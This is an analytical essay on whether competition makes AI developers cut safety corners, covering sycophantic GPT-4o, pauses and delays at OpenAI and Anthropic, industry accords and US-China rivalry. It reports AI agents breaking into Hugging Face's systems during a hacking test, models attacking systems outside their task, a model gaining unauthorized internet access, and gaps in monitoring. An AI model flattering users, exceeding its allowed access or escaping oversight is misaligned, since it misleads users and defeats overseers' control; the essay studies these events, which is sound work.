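In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when their ideas were doubtful or harmful. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and the new version did well on its other tests and with users who tried it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

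The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users were also more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. This suggests that OpenAI wanted people to use the product more. Competition for users may have strengthened that motive, but a monopolist could share it. In its account, OpenAI did not mention a rival's launch or a shortage of time. It had a warning from its testers but gave more weight to users' approval. The case is therefore closer to El and Zou's experiment, in which training a model to please an audience usually made it less honest, than to a race to a finish line.

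The 2024 launch of GPT-4o and the 2025 update need different explanations, though the lawsuits sometimes attribute both to haste. More time before the launch might have exposed more problems in the model, but delaying the update would not have stopped it unless OpenAI had also tested for flattery or listened to the testers.

### A model that Anthropic held back

Developers have also chosen caution while competitors were close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was much better at hacking computer systems than earlier models. These organizations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers gained similar tools. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

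The restriction lasted about two months, and Anthropic has not published what it cost. The company's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, so the cost cannot have been crippling, though revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale. A shortage of computing power may also have made waiting easier, because a company that cannot serve everyone gives up fewer sales by limiting access. The announcement was also excellent publicity for the model.

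Anthropic probably had some room to wait. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Dafoe's account predicts less pressure on a developer with that kind of lead. The lead did not last long. By early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. This doesn't show that OpenAI took advantage of the restriction, because it would have kept improving its models whatever Anthropic did.

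### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some research work at once. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it only on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

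The immediate causes of the pause were an accident and a dangerous test result, and no competitor had to slow down first. This counts against a strong version of Link 2, in which no developer can stop unless the others do. Self-interest may explain the pause just as well as concern for the public does, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The incident also revealed a gap in OpenAI's earlier monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI has not explained why, so the gap could reflect competition, cost or misjudgment.

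OpenAI reports that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It does report that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them, a rare measurement of a safety tax. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips.

The delay may have made Astra safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from tests that imitated the Hugging Face incident and tempted models to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI's previous model tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed these tests itself. It also credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so the delay can explain only part of it.

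OpenAI stopped again on September 20, 23 days after restarting the large run, because a research model had gained limited internet access. This time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. In August it had introduced controls meant to keep a single break-in from giving a model unauthorized internet access, so the measures from the first pause evidently did not cover everything. A longer first pause might have found the weakness. Only internal records could show whether fear of competitors shortened that pause.

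During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and warned that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

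The August pause does not seem to have hurt OpenAI with customers, since Astra apparently helped it gain on Anthropic in the same quarter. A competitor might still have gained on OpenAI in research, which outsiders cannot see, but there is no public record of a company speeding up a model because OpenAI had stopped. The pauses lasted from 11 days to a few weeks, so even a determined competitor would have had little time to change its plans.

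### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic made a longer commitment on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wants the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. It may extend the delay in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

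These transfers are direct evidence that safety effort rose while competitors were close. Amodei described the decision as a precaution, not a response to an incident. But it came after several safety researchers had broken with the company and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices, so a wish to repair its reputation may have contributed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a leading company can lead others to be more careful, because staff and customers reward careful practices. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but gives no figure there.

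Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This rise is better evidence of how investors treat a single developer that waits than September's fall in AI shares, and it contradicts the idea that investors always punish delay. But rumors of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend and could also have raised the price. The delay also applied to a future model, so Anthropic could keep selling its current ones. It is too early to know whether competitors will take advantage of the six-week delay.

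All these delays lasted days, weeks or a couple of months. They show that a frontier developer can stop briefly without an agreement, particularly after a scare or when it has a lead. A hard safety problem might need a pause of a year or more, during which a competitor could overtake the developer and stay ahead, and none of these cases shows that a developer would accept that risk.

### Which cases become public

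Cases like these cannot show how often competition makes developers careless, because most decisions never become public. Suppose developers rushed 10 out of 100 launches and took proper care over the other 90. If journalists reported five of the rushed launches and two of the careful ones, five of the seven reported cases would involve haste, even though only one launch in ten was rushed.

Bad outcomes also change how people remember a decision. A week of testing that would look efficient if the model caused no trouble looks reckless after a scandal. Former employees with a grievance have more reason to talk to journalists than colleagues who thought the tests were adequate, and lawyers look for evidence of haste because it helps their case.

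Companies create the opposite bias when they announce their own caution, because a developer gains from publicizing a dramatic pause but not from admitting that it dropped a test. The public therefore hears mostly about scandals and displays of restraint. It rarely hears about ordinary choices, such as whether to spend two more days checking a result, even though a race would probably cause most of its harm through them.

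All the cases here come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish unusually detailed policies and which journalists cover closely. If weaker competitors neglect safety more, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, the most serious cases may be at companies that disclose much less.

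## Pledges and agreements between rivals

Developers who feel trapped in a race will probably refuse to slow down alone but welcome a rule that slows everyone. Their attempts at joint restraint are therefore a test of Link 2. In a stag hunt, a voluntary pledge may be enough if each company can see that the others are keeping it, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for a rule with penalties.

### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

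In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

The letter is a weak test of Link 2 because it gave developers no way to check on each other, and many of them may have thought a pause unnecessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

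Sixteen companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined them later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits each company would set for itself.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have mostly kept the easier promise, which was to publish a framework. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies that have done so, including Anthropic, but several signers have not. The companies' record on the promise to stop is worse. OpenAI did slow work on Astra because its framework required it, but Anthropic's policy now makes some of its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. The Seoul commitments included no penalty for breaking either promise.

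### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

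Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

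Anthropic committed to the first step alone and left limits on speed to joint action, as Link 2 predicts. Evaluators may be a nuisance, but they need not slow a company down much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays the explanation Anthropic had already given for its reluctance to go further, which is that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The company's six-week delay in November shows that this reluctance had limits.

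Amodei's second essay, published that month, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI systems developing their successors without people) and a broader rule on pacing. He still rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

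### How competitors and staff responded

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the September essay within a day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports that Altman promised to accept similar outside oversight. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought the details needed work but called the direction correct, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Martin sees the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

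A supportive post takes almost no effort, so its details matter more. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring are expensive, and that the slower pace would be worth it. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had offered to work with other frontier developers with or without government support.

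Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, both opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Zuckerberg's position is harder to reconcile with Link 2, which implies that a trapped developer should welcome a joint rule. But he is more optimistic about AI than Amodei, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that sees little danger prefers to race even if its rival would agree to pace itself. Link 2's prediction therefore applies only to developers who think the danger is serious.

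Many employees had asked for outside help before their employers did. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Amodei also signed it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported an early count of 1,134 signatures, and MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day.

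The signers could have asked their own companies to slow down, so their appeal to the government suggests they thought one company's restraint would not be enough. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, similarly report that executives increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. The letter can't show how common this view is, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign it.

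### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

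- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

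The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

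Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, so their signatures are good evidence that the accord doesn't require one. An agreement that needs everyone's signature can demand no more than the least willing signatory will accept. The accord also gives competitors little assurance about each other, because each company's auditors report to its own board. In Gan's model, audits of this kind reduce the risk but do not end the race.

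The accord shows that close rivals can agree on safety measures that do not affect their competitive positions. It provides little evidence about whether developers would accept a binding limit on speed, because the White House did not offer them one.

### The Paris Call and OpenAI's capability limits

A broader group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies joined, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could help prevent accidents, but a company could keep all of these promises without slowing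 down.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in stages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each stage.

Any such limit needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

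(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a chosen set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If it raised that probability to 1/4, its perplexity would fall to 4.

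Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make the model much better at solving problems without improving its text prediction, so a developer that had reached the limit could still use it to make its model more capable.

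Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. That is more useful than another statement of support because it gives a competitor information needed for a real agreement. The two companies still have not agreed on what to limit.

### Whether the companies want safety or protection from competitors

A company might also support regulation because it would keep competitors out. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but it could ruin a small developer. Rules can also favor the largest companies in less obvious ways. In August 2026, the government agreed on a voluntary framework after meeting leading AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that they couldn't see the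 rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and that objection is a reason for stricter outside rules whatever Amodei's motives are.

Supporting a rule is what a trapped developer would do, and also what a developer trying to exclude competitors would do. Other behavior can help to separate them:

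| | If developers feel trapped | If they want to shut out competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Rules they prefer | Limits that slow the leaders, themselves included | Fixed costs that large companies can easily pay |
| Small developers far from the frontier | Happy to exempt them | Want the rules to cover them |
| When their own rank changes | Keep supporting the rules | Support them mainly when ahead |
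| Private lobbying | Matches their public statements | Weakens the limits but keeps the barriers |

The best evidence would be support for a rule that burdens the supporter more than anyone else. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement comes close, because it would restrict the method that Anthropic is counting on, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. But it would also restrict rivals' use of that method.

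The form of a limit also affects who loses more from it. Suppose a leader has an ability of 100 points and a follower has 90, and each gains 10 points a month. If a rule halves both speeds, the leader stays 10 points ahead. If it stops both at 110 until they demonstrate their safeguards, the leader reaches the limit after one month and the follower catches up after two. OpenAI's proposal is of the second kind, so it would hurt the leader more unless the leader could also pass the safety test sooner. Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage" fits the first kind better. This gives the skeptics some support, although a developer that sincerely feared a race would also prefer a rule that let it keep its lead.

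Changes in rank give mixed evidence on whether companies call for a slowdown to protect a lead. Anthropic did not pause in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI, and called for slower progress in 2026, when it was ahead commercially. This fits a wish to protect its lead, though Amodei's explanation, that today's models are dangerous and informative enough to make extra time useful, is also reasonable. But Anthropic asked for speed limits again in November, after OpenAI had gained on it, and delayed its own next model. Musk's support doesn't fit that motive, because xAI is behind the leaders, but it may still be self-interested, since a follower gains if the leaders slow down.

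A third possibility is that some executives support limits because they don't expect to face them. The Trump administration has resisted binding rules, so endorsing one in September carried little risk. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, wrote that technology companies have often paid lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public. A company's internal conduct can also contradict its public position. Basu notes that on the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

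The evidence moderately supports Link 2. The developers most worried about AI ask for joint limits and mostly avoid long delays unilaterally. A wish to exclude competitors does not easily explain why they would propose limits on their own most advanced work. But none of them has yet had to obey a joint limit that required a large sacrifice, so nobody knows how many would keep supporting one.

### Checking compliance, competition law and outsiders

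Even sincere developers would have trouble making an agreement work. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. They could probably notice a large training run that broke an agreement. They would find it harder to notice a new method that doubled what a laboratory got from each chip, or to judge how far a laboratory had exceeded the agreed pace when AI did much of its research. They would also have to alert competitors to cheating without revealing trade secrets, and soon enough to sustain the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

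Competition law is another obstacle. American courts are suspicious of rivals that agree to limit production or delay products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. An agreement to slow AI development would delay a danger rather than a safeguard, but a court might struggle to tell the two kinds of agreement apart if the companies also stood to profit.

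Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies may lawfully ask the government to impose the same limit on all of them. Their lawyers would recommend this whatever their motives, so a company's preference for a public rule over a private agreement is weak evidence of its motives.

If developers outside an agreement don't slow down, the agreement can delay AI progress by no more than its members' lead over them. Suppose the outsiders are six months behind. If the members halve their speed, the outsiders catch up after 12 months. By then the members have made six months' worth of progress, so the delay is six months. If the members stop completely, the outsiders catch up after six months, and the delay is again six months. In general, if the lead is *G* months and the members continue at a fraction *v*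 of their old speed, the outsiders catch up after *G*/(1 − *v*) months, and the delay by then is always *G* months.

Slowing down more sharply therefore doesn't gain more time before the outsiders take the lead. This calculation assumes that outsiders make progress independently. If they rely on copying the leaders, they slow down too, and the agreement gains more time. Otherwise, gaining the extra year or two that Amodei wants would require either a lead of that length or the outsiders' participation. This is why his plan needs its third step and he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement with the Chinese government.

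## Rivalry between states: policies, statements and precedents

Any plan to slow AI down for a year or more depends on China, and American officials often cite China as a reason not to slow down at all. Links 1 and 2 apply to governments if they want the power that advanced AI might bring, fear that a rival will get it first, and push developers to hurry because of that fear. American leaders openly say that they want this power and fear a rival getting it first. It is less clear how hard they have pushed developers, or whether the Chinese government has the same goal.

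### What the United States is trying to win

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes its first line: "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promised more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the country had to win the race to remain "the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

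When Amodei and other executives called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports. The reply expresses Link 1, though it shows only what the president believes or wants others to believe, not how large the prize is. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House accord. In November, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details, but he would have had little reason to discuss guardrails with Xi if he saw AI only as a race.

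American officials also disagree about what winning means. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the next month, some Biden officials came to think AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first. Several of Trump's advisers have rejected that view. Transformer quotes one of them, Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of China's.

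Models that assume a single winner-take-all prize are a poor fit for a contest for market share, which has no finish line. States in such a contest can also adopt policies that would make no sense in a race to AGI. For example, the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. Officials who thought a few months' lead would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let China buy the hardware to catch up.

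The Action Plan mostly helps companies develop AI faster by removing regulations, speeding up construction and buying more AI for the government. It does not require them to go faster. A commission that advises Congress on China had gone further in 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. But developers were already spending as fast as they could raise money, so it is hard to tell how much the government has sped them up.

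### Whether China is in the same race

China's main policy for spreading AI through its economy, AI Plus, dates from August 2025. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer notes that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI but promises only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

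Beijing still wants to move quickly. The government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In July 2026, its economic planning agency compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On November 3 the agency promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards covering a model's whole life cycle. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that it also offered companies transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", in which they can try out products under looser rules. 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) quotes an agency official, Wang Ruomeng, as saying that no company, industry or country could solve the problem of AI safety alone.

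The strongest Chinese statement on the danger came two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青 added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), which suggests that its editors took the warning seriously.

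The essay asks governments to balance development with safety, leave companies room to experiment, and start cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, but it does not propose slowing down. It also blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for destroying trust through export controls. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. But an essay in the journal may express its editors' views without changing government policy.

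Official Chinese safety guidance first described a scenario in which humans lose control of AI in 2024, and Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). This distrust could lead Beijing to refuse American proposals even when it shares the fears behind them.

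Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they are pursuing AGI. They have had much less money for this than OpenAI. Zhipu had raised roughly $2 billion, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The public record therefore suggests that China's government is competing hard for the economic benefits of AI, while some of its companies are pursuing the more ambitious goal that worries Washington. Public documents would not reveal a secret military project, and priorities can change quickly. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models with strong hacking abilities could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. That threat gives Beijing a military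 reason to want equally strong models, regardless of what AI Plus omits.

### How close the contest is

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so officials were using the model to justify a decision they had already made.

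Sam Altman's reaction is better evidence for Link 2. He praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a clear statement that the company was changing its schedule because of a rival. OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, within days, but Altman had already promised it for around then before R1 appeared, so it isn't clear which releases he moved or whether any of them lost testing time.

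R1 alarmed people more than its usefulness warranted. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the Chinese models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Like R1, most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

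Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of the tasks they could complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Closed models could therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)), a gap of 0.8 of a doubling. The gap shrinks by about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5), so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. The trends may not hold, because a follower that learns by copying the leader has less to copy as it gets closer.

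These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries, because American developers have stronger models that they have not released and Alibaba keeps its most powerful model closed. Still, a gap of three to seven months is small enough for the competitive pressure Dafoe describes, in which a little extra effort can change who leads. It also makes the fear of being overtaken reasonable, even if the Chinese government has no plan to reach AGI first.

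### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government put direct pressure on an AI developer in its dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. The government refused to accept any restrictions on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of military contracts.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its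 models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company filed its request on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case shows that a developer can lose government business by limiting what its models may do, and other developers will have noticed. But Anthropic's limits concerned how the military could use Claude, not how quickly the company trained or tested it, so the case provides little evidence about Link 3. It is also doubtful evidence that rivalry with China was the cause. A government that cared only about speed would have kept one of the best American models and accepted two restrictions. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who controls the technology. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary, likewise presents the designation as a sign of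 deep contradictions within the American government over control of AI.

### How talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), published before most of these events, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. If leaders keep hearing that a rival is racing, they may start to race themselves, and the rival may then do the same.

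The stag hunt described earlier shows when this can happen. With the payoffs used there, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose two governments face those payoffs and each puts the chance at 75 percent, so both hold back. Speeches and newspaper advertisements then persuade one of them that the chance is only 60 percent, and it begins to race. The other sees this and races too, which gives the first government evidence that the speeches were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference, because both governments would race whatever they believed.

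There is some evidence that the first step has happened. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent judgment that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was built "almost entirely" by people associated with the United States.

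There is less evidence for the second step, in which China responds. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's remark, reported in an article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his theory.

Policy also drives talk of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious goals. American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan. Since then, actions have probably mattered more than rhetoric. The *Qiushi* essay criticizes export controls, which would have given China a reason to build its own chips even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

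### The missile gap and the German bomb

The United States has twice hurried to build nuclear weapons because it feared a rival that turned out to be far behind. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the Americans had.

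Kennedy's administration still built up a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness in long-range ones. It then expanded its long-range force until it passed the American total around 1970. This is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, since a false alarm was followed by a real race. But the false alarm can't explain why the build-up continued after officials knew it was false. By then, the air force wanted the missiles and Kennedy had promised voters strength. The Soviet Union might also have expanded its force without any American alarm.

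Fear of a German atomic bomb spread mostly in secret. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and scientists who had fled the Nazis warned the American government that Germany might build a bomb first. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany's research stayed small. The Americans did not know this until November 1944, when papers they captured in Strasbourg showed that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The Americans tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

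A government can set off a race by keeping its research secret, as well as by talking about a race. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

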